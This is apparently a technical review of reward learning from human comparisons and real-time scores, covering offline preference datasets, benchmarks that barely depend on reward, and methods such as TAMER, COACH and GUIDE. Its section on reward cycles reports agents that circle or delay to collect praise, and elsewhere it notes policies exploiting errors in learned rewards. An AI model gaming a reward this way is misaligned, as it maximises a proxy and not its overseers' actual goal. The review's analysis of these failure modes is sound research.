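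The assumption about the behaviour policy can reconcile the two results, as an example shows. A task has two steps with actions A and B at each, and the first action does not affect the situation at the second step. Half the recorded trajectories are AB and half are BA. Each action appears in half the data at each step, so the per-step ratio of a policy that always plays AA is 2. If A is better than B by one point at both steps, AB and BA have equal rewards, and raters split evenly between them. The same happens if A is worse than B by one point at both steps. The best trajectory is AA in the first case and BB in the second, but no number of these comparisons can distinguish the two cases.

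A single policy that chose A or B with equal probability at each step would also have produced AA and BB, and comparing those two settles the question. Data like the AB and BA set could easily arise when, for instance, a company pools recordings from two operators, each with fixed habits. The per-step guarantee does not cover such a pool, even if every action in it is common.

Even when the guarantee applies, judging whole trajectories can require more data than labelling the reward at every step. For tasks of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, the number of trajectories needed grows as H⁴. The paper proves that no method can avoid this growth when each trajectory has a single overall score. Its upper bound for comparisons grows at the same rate, apart from constants that depend on the preference model. With a reward label at every step, the known lower bound grows as H³. Doubling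 the length of a task therefore requires 16 times as many trajectories, but might require only 8 times as many with per-step labels.

The assumption that rewards add up matters even more. If a lock opens only when all 20 of its two-way switches are right, a trajectory with 19 correct switches gets the same failing label as one with none. The paper proves that any learner may need exponentially many trajectories for goals of this kind, even when the per-step ratio is at most 2. For 20 switches, the bound implies that a learner may need more than 260,000 trajectories to bring the expected shortfall below one eighth. Comparing trajectories by whether the lock opened would add no information, but a rater who can see partial progress could add a great deal. This is a good reason to let people judge clips as well as final outcomes.

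### Choosing questions from a stored pool

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied stored pools experimentally. Like Christiano and colleagues, they asked the rater about the pairs of clips on which several reward networks disagreed most, but they drew the pairs from existing recordings. After the last answer, they labeled every recorded step with the learned reward and trained the policy with offline reinforcement learning.

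Most of the experiments used a program as the rater. Scores are on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained offline on the true reward. In a small simulated maze, with no more than 15 comparisons, choosing questions by disagreement scored 93.5 and choosing them at random scored 78.2. Choosing by disagreement did better on four of the five main tasks and worse on the fifth, a traffic simulation. These results are averages of only three runs, and they depend on the offline learning algorithm. With a different algorithm, choosing at random scored 87.0 in the same maze, while choosing by disagreement scored 54.8.

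Agents could also learn new tasks from old recordings. One dataset contained only trips between random points in an open maze. Using one researcher's comparisons, an agent learned to circle the maze counter-clockwise, although no recorded trip was a complete circuit. In another maze, an agent learned from 25 comparisons to reach its goal by a longer route that avoided a forbidden area.

They also recorded 1,000 trajectories of random movement by a cart with a pole attached. In this data, the pole was upright and the cart in view for an average of 23 of every 200 steps. The policy learned from comparisons kept the pole upright and the cart in view for 111 steps. Agents trained on other comparisons of the same recordings learned to spin the pole clockwise or counter-clockwise.

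The data contain no complete circuits of the maze, so they don't cover the task when coverage is measured by whole trajectories. But they do contain pieces of the circuit, and with a reward for each step, the offline algorithm could join pieces of different trips into a route that nobody had recorded. For tasks like this, per-step coverage is a better guide than whole-trajectory coverage.

In a pilot study, all six participants taught the agent to circle the maze. In the maze with a goal, 15 comparisons from one person gave an average raw score of about 120 when chosen at random and 117 when chosen by disagreement. Training on the true reward gave 134.6, and a random policy got about 45. The comparisons clearly helped, but choosing them by disagreement was no better than choosing them at random, because each person had answered only 100 questions and there was little to choose from.

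### Benchmarks that barely need a reward

Before testing their method, Shin and colleagues checked whether the usual benchmarks could be used to tell if a reward had been learned. They chose D4RL, a widely used collection of recorded behaviour for offline reinforcement learning. For each dataset, they replaced the true reward at every step with either zero or the dataset's average reward, then trained a policy as usual.

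| Recorded data | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, medium skill | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Two-legged runner, medium skill | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| Two-legged runner, random movement | 11 | −49 | −48 |
| Ball in a small maze, many different goals | 104 | 57 | 55 |

On five of the 14 locomotion, maze and traffic datasets, the constant average reward did better than the true reward. The rewards mattered most in datasets with random movement or trips to many different goals.

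This happens because offline learning algorithms are designed to keep the policy close to the recorded data. The algorithm in the table trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to more reward than expected. When every reward is zero, all the weights are equal and the policy just imitates the data. If the data come from a competent runner, the policy also runs competently. A constant positive reward can also guide the policy, because it favours long episodes. If an episode ends when the robot falls, the policy learns to favour actions that keep the robot upright.

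Many reported successes of learning from stored comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because a constant reward can score almost as well. On the recordings of a medium-skilled runner, the method of Shin and colleagues scored 103 on the scale from 0 to 100, but a constant reward scores 97 without any comparisons. Only the remaining six points could be due to the rater, and readers can't tell this from a paper that reports only the 103.

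The problem depends on both the dataset and the algorithm. On a dataset of the runner's practice history, the algorithm in the table scored 3,935 points with a constant reward, close to the 4,138 it scored with the true reward. Another common algorithm scored 1,145 with the constant reward and 5,603 with the true one. A fair test therefore has to use the same algorithm for the constant-reward baseline and the learned reward.

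### Ten comparisons per task

More recently, researchers have studied how few comparisons a stored pool needs. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used ten per task in *OPRIDE*. They argue that choosing questions by how much reward models disagree wastes some of the questions. The models may disagree strongly about two poor ways of searching a room, but the answer makes no difference if the best policy would use neither.

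OPRIDE therefore trains a value function for each of its reward models to estimate how much reward will follow from a given situation. It picks the pair of recorded trajectories for which two value functions differ most in their estimates of how much better one trajectory is than the other. When it trains the final policy, it also gives less weight to future rewards where the value estimates vary most. This is another form of pessimism because it limits how much uncertain future rewards can influence the present choice.

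On ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, Yang and colleagues report an average score of 65.3 for their method, against 57.0 for the best of four older methods. On six tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, the averages were 56.8 and 52.8. Choosing the questions well made a large difference on some tasks, such as inserting a peg, where the full method scored 79.0 and a version with random questions scored 13.8. But choosing by disagreement beat random choice on only three of the seven tasks in that test.

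Yang and colleagues also trained policies with a zero reward and with the true reward multiplied by minus one. Four of the tasks they used for this also appear in their main comparison.

| Task | Zero reward | Negated true reward | Best older method | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 57.5 | 4.6 | 30.7 | 59.1 |
| Push past a wall | 81.9 | 17.6 | 89.2 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 44.0 | 51.3 | 45.4 |
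| Sweep | 29.0 | 24.9 | 73.0 | 78.5 |

On the push task, OPRIDE with ten comparisons scored only 1.6 points higher than a zero reward, and all four older methods scored lower than that zero reward. On the soccer task, a policy trained to do the opposite of what was wanted came within 1.4 points of OPRIDE. The sweep task is much better evidence that the comparisons helped, since OPRIDE scored more than twice as much as any of the uninformative rewards. Yang and colleagues had deliberately made their datasets harder by taking only 5% of the data from a scripted policy that could do the task, but scores on some tasks still hardly depended on the reward.

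Their theoretical analysis separates error that depends on coverage and shrinks with more recorded trajectories from error that shrinks with more comparisons. Adding comparisons reduces only the second kind, so ten good ones can be enough when the recordings are rich, but a thousand may not be enough when the recordings are poor.

### Better predictions, similar policies

A better reward model may not produce a better policy. Zhou and Biyik compared their method with four other ways of tracking uncertainty on 12 D4RL datasets, with 60 simulated comparisons for each. Across all datasets, their method predicted unseen preferences at least as well as the others. But when they used each reward model to train policies with the same offline algorithm, the policies all performed about equally well, and either matched policies trained on the true reward or did slightly worse.

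Insensitive benchmarks explain only part of this result, since policies trained with zero reward scored at the lower end of the range on most of these datasets. It seems more likely that all five reward models ranked the recorded behaviour well enough for the offline algorithm, which stays close to that behaviour, so slightly more accurate predictions would improve the policies little. This is encouraging for anyone with a fixed set of comparisons and a modest budget.

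Zhou and Biyik also tested the five methods on a crowd-sourced dataset of labels from real people. None of the methods predicted these labels well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect the raters had conflicting preferences, which a single reward function cannot represent. Results with simulated raters, who all share one reward function, may therefore overstate how much choosing the questions reduces the number of labels needed.

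### Checking whether a fixed set will do

A fixed set of comparisons is a reasonable choice if the data cover the final policy's behaviour, the policy stays near the data, the goal is stable, and somebody can check the result. Developers can test each of these conditions.

Because the best policy is unknown, the developer can check coverage using the trained policy instead, by measuring how often the data contain the action it prefers in each recorded situation. If the search robot now always starts with the coat but did so in only one recorded search in a hundred, there is little evidence for the reward assigned to that choice. The pairs are worth checking too. If the two clips never differ in whether the robot broke something, the comparisons cannot teach it to be careful. A few well-chosen questions may fill this gap in a stored pool, but with a closed set the developer has to keep the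 policy away from the behaviour in question or collect new data.

A developer can check whether the policy stays close enough to the data by training several versions, each with a weaker restraint than the last. If the predicted reward keeps rising while the reward networks' predictions for the policy's behaviour increasingly diverge, this suggests that the policy is exploiting errors in the predicted reward. The restraint can also be so strong that the policy merely imitates the recordings. Training once with zero reward shows how much of the performance comes from imitation.

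The owner's goals may also change, for example if they move house or start to care more about noise than speed. Asking the rater to repeat a sample of the old comparisons will reveal this if the answers differ by more than the rater's usual inconsistency. The recordings can still be useful when their labels are outdated. Shin and colleagues taught agents several different behaviours from the same maze recordings by collecting new comparisons.

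The last condition is the hardest to check by calculation. Accuracy on a held-back part of the fixed set is not an adequate test, as Tien and colleagues showed with their robots. Someone has to watch the finished policy act, in a simulator or under supervision, and compare a few of its trajectories with the best recorded ones. For a robot that looks for keys, an afternoon of supervised searches would be enough. If even a few trial runs would be too dangerous, there is no direct way to find out whether the fixed set was good enough. If the trial runs go badly, the rater can add judgments of them to the data as new comparisons on the current policy's behaviour, which is the first step towards refreshed comparisons.

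## How does an agent learn from a person who scores it as it acts?

Each real-time score refers to something the current policy has just done, so the data automatically stay up to date as the policy changes. But the score arrives late, when the agent may already be doing something else. It is also only a number, so the algorithm has to rely on an assumption about what the person meant by it.

The same feedback can teach a robot different things, depending on the learning algorithm. Suppose the search robot lifts a sofa cushion and the owner presses a "+1" button. The TAMER algorithm assumes the owner considers lifting the cushion a good action in that situation. COACH assumes the owner considers it better than what the robot usually does there. GUIDE treats the press as a reward and adds it to any other reward the robot receives.

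### Scores as the quality of an action

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The trainer watches the agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's score for taking action a in situation s. It always takes the action with the highest predicted score. When the trainer gives a score h, the agent moves its prediction towards h in proportion to the error, h − Ĥ(s, a). The agent doesn't update its predictions when the trainer presses nothing, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

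Ordinary reinforcement learning has to add up rewards far into the future, because the benefit of an action may come much later. TAMER uses only the next predicted score. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered the later consequences when giving a score. The owner praises the robot for walking to the sofa because the keys may be there, so the robot doesn't have to work out that the walk is worthwhile. It only has to learn to predict scores, which is much easier. But the agent can do only as well as the trainer's information allows.

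The predicted scores only need to rank the actions correctly. The agent also doesn't need to try actions at random, because a trainer who keeps punishing an action eventually pushes its predicted score below that of another action, which the agent then tries. This fails only if there are good actions the trainer doesn't know about.

In the original experiments, nine people trained agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of about 66 lines by the third game. A conventional algorithm that Knox and Stone tried themselves cleared about 30 lines after hundreds of games. The best published methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game but showed no learning in their first 500 games.

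Another 19 people trained agents on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Their agents did better than a well-tuned conventional learner for the first five episodes and about as well after that. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others. In both tasks, human scores sped up the agent's early learning but didn't raise its final level of skill.

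### Spreading a late score over recent actions

A Tetris agent places less than one piece per second, so people can judge each placement. The Mountain Car agent acts about every 0.15 seconds. By the time a person has reacted, the car has taken several more actions, and TAMER has to estimate which action the score was for.

It does this with an assumed probability distribution f for the person's delay. If the agent was in a situation from time t_s to time t_e, and the score arrived at time t_f, the weight of that situation is

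$$w = \int_{t_f - t_e}^{t_f - t_s} f(t)\,dt$$

A situation's weight is the probability that the score was a delayed response to it. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds was equally likely. The interval is 3.8 seconds long, so the probability density f is 1/3.8, or about 0.263 per second. A situation that began 2 seconds before the score and ended 1 second before it gets a weight of 1 × 0.263, or about 0.26.

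For the search robot, the last five seconds before a score might look like this:

| What the robot did | Seconds before the score | Weight, delay of 0.2–4 s | Weight, delay of 0.2–0.6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walked to the sofa | 5 to 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lifted the cushion | 4 to 2 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Looked underneath | 2 to 1 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Turned towards the door | 1 to 0 | 0.21 | 1 |

With the wide interval, lifting the cushion gets most of the credit, but the turn towards the door also gets some. This does little harm if the robot sometimes turns towards the door after doing something bad, because praise and blame for the turn then partly cancel out. With the narrow interval, which Knox and Stone used for Mountain Car, the turn gets all the credit. If the owner took three seconds to react, the robot would credit the wrong action every time.

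TAMER and its successor, Deep TAMER, also use the weights differently. The original method compares the score with the weighted sum of the predictions. After a score of +1 in the example, it is satisfied if 0.53 times the prediction for lifting, plus 0.26 times the prediction for looking, plus 0.21 times the prediction for turning equals 1. Predictions of 1 for all three would do, but so would a high one for turning and low ones for the rest. Deep TAMER instead minimises

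$$w\,[\hat{H}(s,a) - h]^2$$

for each action separately. This pulls all three predictions towards 1, most strongly for lifting the cushion.

Researchers have assumed very different delays between an agent's action and the person's score for it. Knox and Stone assumed one of the shortest, for an agent that moved through a small grid of cells (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*). MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues later tested a method called COACH on a robot (*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, 2017). Arumugam, Lee and colleagues extended COACH to neural networks and the video game Minecraft (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, 2019).

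| Study | Task | Assumed delay |
|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone | Mountain Car | anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 s |
| Knox and Stone | Grid of cells | anywhere from 0.15 to 0.4 s |
| MacGlashan and colleagues | Wheeled robot | fixed, about 0.2 s |
| Warnell and colleagues | Atari Bowling | anywhere from 0.2 to 4 s |
| Arumugam and colleagues | Minecraft | fixed, just over 1 s |
| Zhang and colleagues | Bowling | fixed, 2 s |
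| Zhang and colleagues | Treasure hunt, hide-and-seek | fixed, 1 s |

Reaction time can't explain differences this large. People also wait to see how an action turns out, which takes longer in some tasks than in others. Warnell and colleagues noticed that their Bowling trainers usually waited to see how many pins fell, so their scores came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered.

They also tried a different distribution, suggested in the original TAMER work, that makes delays of about half a second most likely. It gives delays of more than two seconds a probability of about 1%, compared with 53% under the uniform distribution. Agents trained with the uniform distribution learned better. Different people trained the two groups, nine in one and eight in the other, but the size of the mismatch makes the result easy to believe. A developer should therefore measure the delay on the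 task rather than rely on general figures for human reaction times.

### Deep TAMER's 15 minutes of Bowling

The original TAMER predicts scores as a weighted sum of features that a designer has chosen. This isn't enough when the agent's only input is the screen. In Atari Bowling, two successive screen images contain 51,200 numbers. Warnell and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network, but a network that large can't learn to interpret images from a few minutes of scores. They therefore first trained part of it, without human input, to compress screen images into 100 numbers and reconstruct the images from those numbers. Only a small network that takes the 100 numbers as input had to learn from people's scores.

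Deep TAMER also uses each score many times. It stores every score with the recent actions it might refer to, and trains on a sample from this store every ten steps. People gave a score about once every 25 steps, or roughly 1,000 times in a session.

Nine trainers each played two games, practised scoring an agent for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. After 7 minutes, the agents' average game score was higher than the trainers' own average. After 15 minutes, it was also higher than a professional game tester's. Six of the nine agents played better than their trainers.

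None of the other methods tested came close to Deep TAMER in the same 15 minutes. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, Double DQN and A3C, learned nothing useful. Several such algorithms score only 35 to 70 points out of 270 even after days of training. The original TAMER, taught by a separate group of nine trainers, also failed. Deep TAMER did better than the previous best method for this game, which learned from recordings of human play.

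Bowling suits this approach unusually well. The game is hard to play, but anyone can judge a throw by seeing how many pins have fallen, and only a few actions affect each throw. The game also gives reward rarely, which probably explains why the standard algorithms struggle. Warnell and colleagues showed that a few minutes of scoring can be enough for a task like this, but they tested no other game, so their result doesn't show how common such tasks are.

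### Scores as improvement on the agent's habits

TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same score whatever the agent usually does. Knox and Stone already doubted this because they suspected that trainers expect more as the agent improves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested the assumption by asking people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow cell quickly without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green cells, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest route around them.

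The participants knew from the start which kind of dog they had. After each step, they scored the dog on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats). Each dog went on three walks. It behaved according to its type on the first two, but every dog took the "alright" route on the third. The first step of that third walk was the same in all three groups, and the researchers compared the scores each group gave it.

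| Earlier behaviour | Mean score for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised an action when it improved on the agent's earlier behavior and punished it when it didn't, so the score depends on the agent's policy as well as on the action.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that such scores resemble what reinforcement learning calls the advantage. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual. Let V(s) be what it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage is

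$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose the agent has three actions, with values of 1, 2 and 3. If it nearly always takes the worst one, V is about 1. The middle action then has an advantage of about 2 − 1 = +1, so a trainer who scores by advantage would praise it. Once the agent nearly always takes the best action, V is about 3 and the middle action's advantage is about 2 − 3 = −1. The trainer would now punish the middle action, although its value is still 2.

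| What the agent usually does | Score for action worth 1 | Score for action worth 2 | Score for action worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action worth 1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Takes the action worth 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Takes the action worth 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The last column also shows why trainers praise less over time. The best action earns +2 when it is new and nothing once it is a habit.

The dog experiment only partly fits this account. An "alright" dog that took its usual route should have scored about zero, and a "good" dog that took a worse route than usual should have scored lowest. The "alright" dog had the lowest mean score instead, though the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. People may have been punishing the dog for failing to improve. The experiment is good evidence that scores depend on the policy, but weaker evidence that they equal the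 advantage.

COACH, which stands for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, assumes that they do. It has no model of the scores and uses each one to change the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the step size and f is the person's score. The last term, the gradient, is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely. A positive score therefore makes the action more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and the policy doesn't change when the person gives no score. If the scores are advantages, these changes on average increase the agent's long-term reward, and learning settles on a policy that no small change would improve.

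COACH applies each score to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time. It also gives some credit to the actions before that, with less for older actions. On a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, the credit from an ordinary score halved for every 0.45 seconds further back. The credit from a special +4 button took almost four minutes to halve, so the trainer could use it to praise a whole manoeuvre.

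One of the researchers taught the TurtleBot five behaviours in less than two minutes each. In one, the robot first learned to follow a pink ball. The trainer used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and then pressed +4, after which the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed on the two that combined several skills. This was a demonstration by one expert, without measured scores, so it is weak evidence of how well other people would do.

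However, the comparison exposed a weakness in TAMER. The trainer used many rapid presses to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. When the trainer rewarded this with a single press, the robot drove off.

This happens because TAMER treats a score as a target for its prediction. Suppose the rapid presses had raised the predicted score for staying to 5, and the predicted score for driving forward was 3. A single +1 pulls the prediction for staying down from 5 towards 1, and once it falls below 3, the robot drives forward instead. A trainer who praises less as the robot improves can therefore undo the training. COACH avoids this because any positive score makes the scored action more likely.

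### Deep COACH, and trainers who mean something else

Arumugam and colleagues replaced COACH's simple policy with a neural network that takes Minecraft images as input. As in Deep TAMER, they trained the image-processing part beforehand and reused stored scores. They also kept the policy's preferences among actions weak so that a few scores could change what the agent did, since a trainer who sees no response may give up.

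Two of the researchers trained the agent to walk to a gold block and to circle a room clockwise. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 scores. Most of the scores came early and were mainly negative, and the researchers gave fewer as the agent improved. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it often stopped while circling the room. It sometimes lost what it had learned and never recovered.

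The delay window caused some of this. Deep TAMER spread each score over actions from the previous 0.2 to 2 seconds. When scores came in quick succession, their windows overlapped and covered both left and right turns, and the agent sometimes turned back and forth without getting anywhere. Both trainers knew the algorithms well, and they tuned the settings informally, so it is unclear how the two methods would compare if ordinary users did the training.

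COACH also depends on what the trainer means by a score. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of trainer. One gives the immediate reward of each action, one says whether the action matches the intended policy, and one gives the advantage. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, TAMER chose badly when the scores were immediate rewards, because it doesn't add up later rewards. It also had difficulty when the scores were advantages.

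The original COACH has a different problem with the first two kinds of trainer, because it does not discount later rewards. Suppose that going left gives a reward of 4 now and 10 one step later, and going right gives 10 now and nothing later. If a reward one step later counts for half as much, left is worth 4 + 5 = 9 and right is worth 10. COACH would go left because it counts both rewards in full and gets 14. Shah and colleagues correct this with a variant called E-COACH and prove that it converges with all three kinds of trainer. Their proofs assume consistent scores given without delay, so they do not establish that E-COACH works with a real person.

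### Why praise can make an agent go in circles

The simplest way to use real-time scores, feeding them to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as rewards, can fail badly. If the owner praises the search robot for stepping towards the sofa but doesn't punish it for stepping back, the robot can get more praise by stepping back and forth than by finding the keys. This is a reward cycle, a loop of behaviour with a positive total score.

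How tempting the loop is depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent cares about the future. A reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as one now. If the loop earns an average of 0.5 per step, it is worth

$$\frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}$$

in total. With γ = 0.9, this comes to 5. With γ = 0.99, it comes to 50, so even a score of +20 for finding the keys would be too small to tempt the robot out of the loop. With γ = 1, the total is infinite. Finding the keys ends the search and therefore the praise, so no finite reward for finding them would be enough. TAMER in effect uses γ = 0 and doesn't have this problem.

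People praise agents more than they punish them, which makes reward cycles more common. Knox and Stone looked at 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or Mountain Car. Of these, 45 gave more total praise than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. This held even for people whose Tetris agents played terribly.

The researchers then took the score predictions that agents had learned from 19 Mountain Car trainers and used them as rewards for a far-sighted learner. With a discount factor of γ = 1, the car ended up with the worst possible performance for all 19 trainers, and with γ = 0.99 it did so for 18. The researchers watched five of the failed agents, and all were going in circles. The total predicted score rose as performance fell, so the agents were successfully maximising an objective that didn't match the task.

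But these trainers had worked with a short-sighted agent and might have scored a far-sighted one differently. Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which 42 people trained agents to cross a grid of 30 cells, with γ set between 0 and 1 from the start. Success still became rarer as γ rose. The trainers adapted somewhat, and those with far-sighted agents punished more. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that the agent hardly responded to praise and that "only [the punishment] key stroke worked". Even so, 35 of the 42 sets of learned scores contained at least one loop with a positive total.

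If people's scores were advantages, an agent couldn't gain from a habitual loop. An advantage is measured against the agent's usual behavior, so it averages zero over that behavior. Praise for circling the sofa would fade as circling became normal. Real trainers do praise less over time, but the 35 loops suggest that they don't reduce their praise by exactly the right amount.

Making an agent short-sighted prevents the loops, but the agent can then only repeat what the trainer has praised, while a far-sighted agent can find a new route if something blocks the old one. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes a later version of TAMER that keeps the agent far-sighted by changing the task. Reaching the goal no longer ends the run, so the agent can keep collecting praise afterwards and has no reason to avoid the goal. This worked in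 simple simulated tasks. Trainers can also correct loops while they are watching, but Poole and Lee point out that new loops are harder to catch once the trainer has left.

### Adding scores to the environment's reward

GUIDE uses scores as rewards in spite of this risk. At each step t, it adds the observer's score to the reward that the environment gives:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{human}} + r_t^{\text{env}}$$

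It then passes the total of the two rewards to DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with γ = 0.99. In the treasure hunt, the environment gives +10 for finding the treasure and −1 for every step, so the agent gets no guidance on where to look, but an observer can reward a promising search long before it succeeds.

If an observer's scores averaged more than +1 per step, they would outweigh the time penalty, and the agent could gain by delaying. The 15-second limit on each episode restricts how much it could gain this way, and observers can lower their scores when they see it delaying.

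The sliding pointer also makes delay easier to correct. Because there is a score for every moment, GUIDE shifts the whole stream back by one or two seconds. Zhang and colleagues chose these values in preliminary tests on themselves and used them for everyone. The shift can't be right for every observer, and people with faster reflexes tended to train better hide-and-seek agents. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the faster observers' scores matched the agent's actions more closely.

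Most earlier studies of real-time scores had fewer than ten trainers, often including the designers. Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults with no experience of the tasks or algorithms. Each gave ten minutes of continuous scores in three tasks: a version of Bowling, the treasure hunt, and a game of hide-and-seek in which the agent had to catch a program-controlled opponent. As they did, a second network learned to imitate their scores. This network then did the scoring while the agent trained for another ten minutes without anyone watching.

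The researchers compared GUIDE with two standard algorithms, DDPG and SAC, which learned from the environment's reward alone. They also adapted Deep TAMER to continuous actions and gave it the same amount of human scoring. In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. On the other two tasks, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than DDPG's, and GUIDE reached the standard algorithms' level in half the training time. Averaged over all 50 people, its success rate was up to 40 percentage points above the adapted Deep TAMER's.

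In this version of Bowling, a human score adds little because the agent receives a reward for the pins after every roll. Guidance on where to explore helps much more in the treasure hunt, where success is rare at first. After two minutes of scoring, agents were uncovering the maze faster than those trained with DDPG alone, though DDPG eventually caught up on this measure.

The comparison with DDPG is more informative because the two methods differ mainly in the use of human scores. The adapted Deep TAMER learned from human scores without the environment's reward, so it may have succeeded less often simply because it had less information. Its lower success rate therefore doesn't show that adding up scores is a better way to interpret them. A fairer test would give both methods the same environmental reward.

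Zhang and colleagues also trained agents with a hand-written formula in place of the observer. It rewarded exploration while the target was out of sight and closeness once the target came into view. Agents trained by the 15 people who had done best on a set of cognitive tests performed almost as well as the formula's agents, but the formula has no delay, drift or noise and doesn't need anyone's attention. A developer who can write such a formula doesn't need human scores. The scores are more useful for tasks like the search for the keys, where nobody can write one, but none of GUIDE's three tasks was like that.

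## How consistent are real-time scores, and does turning them into comparisons help?

In GUIDE, observers score the agent for ten minutes, and then a second network supplies the scores. This network learns by regression, adjusting its predictions to be as close as possible to the recorded scores. If an observer gives +0.6 for circling a table in the second minute and −0.2 for doing so again in the eighth, the closest single prediction is the average, +0.2.

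Worse, a shifting standard can reverse the ranking of two behaviours. Suppose the robot searches clumsily at first and the owner, who expects little, gives it +0.5. Later it searches well, but the owner now expects that and gives only +0.3. A network that predicts both scores perfectly will assign the clumsy search a higher reward.

Collecting more scores doesn't necessarily help. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) simulated a trained agent advising one that was still learning. More frequent advice barely raised the learner's reward, while more consistent advice raised it a lot. When the advice was inconsistent, giving more of it slightly lowered the reward.

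### Where the inconsistency comes from

One person's scores can vary because their standard shifts or their attention lapses. Scores also vary between people, who may want different things or use the scale differently.

The virtual-dog experiment is good evidence that the standard depends on what the agent did before. But each participant trained only one kind of dog, so the experiment compared groups of people and didn't follow one person's standard over time. Ji and Chen looked for a shift in the standard in GUIDE's recordings. They used an image-recognition network to describe each short clip, mapped the clips so that similar ones lay close together, and coloured each clip by its score. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, neighbouring clips often had very different scores, though the pattern was weaker in Bowling.

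They also chose eight clips per task from one person's recordings and paired each with the most similar clip at least 100 steps away in time. The clips in each pair looked almost identical, but their scores were far apart.

This evidence is largely visual, and random lapses of attention would produce much the same map. The image network may also miss details that mattered to the observer. A more direct check would plot the difference in score between similar clips against the time between them. The difference should grow with time if the observer's standard drifts, but not if their attention lapses now and then.

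The best measurements of how well people agree with themselves come from a different task. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) showed 90 online workers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. The second 100 clips were the same as the first 100, but the workers weren't told. Half the workers marked each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10.

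| Judgment | Counts as agreement | Average self-agreement | Agreement from random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Same answer | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | Same score | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

The chance agreement in the last column assumes that people pick every answer equally often. Real scores cluster, so chance agreement would be somewhat higher. Even so, people who scored from 0 to 10 were about as consistent as people who chose between good and bad, if scores within two points of each other count as agreement. A learning algorithm that treats a 6 and a 7 as different will mostly fit noise.

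Lapses of attention probably explain some of the disagreement, but the study doesn't show how much. White and colleagues list attention and fatigue among the open problems for rating methods but measured neither, so this explanation has the weakest evidence of the three.

Yu and colleagues also found shifts that lapses can't easily explain. After correcting for the number of tests, 27 of the 45 people who gave scores had a significantly different pattern in the second half, as did 15 of the 45 who chose between good and bad. Average ratings rose by more than 5% of the scale for 48 of the 90 people and fell by more than 5% for 26. Both halves used the same clips, so the change was in the people. Ji and Chen suspect that people become stricter, and most of these people became more generous, but this robot didn't improve between the two halves, so nobody had a reason to expect more of it.

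There is strong evidence that people score differently. In this study, each person's scores differed significantly, on average, from those of 37 of the 44 other people who used the same scale. For good/bad answers, the average was about 26 of 44. Kharyal and colleagues let each of eight people choose how many grades to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some people used a grade for only one clip.

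Such differences affected the result in GUIDE's experiments, though they may be harmless if one person simply gives higher scores than another. Zhang and colleagues gave their 50 observers six short cognitive tests, and people who did well on them tended to train better agents. The tests that best predicted an agent's performance involved mentally rotating shapes and fitting them together.

### How Pref-GUIDE turns scores into comparisons

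Pref-GUIDE keeps the live part of GUIDE and changes how the second network learns. Ji and Chen reasoned that a person's standard may drift over ten minutes but changes little in five seconds, so they compare only scores given close together in time.

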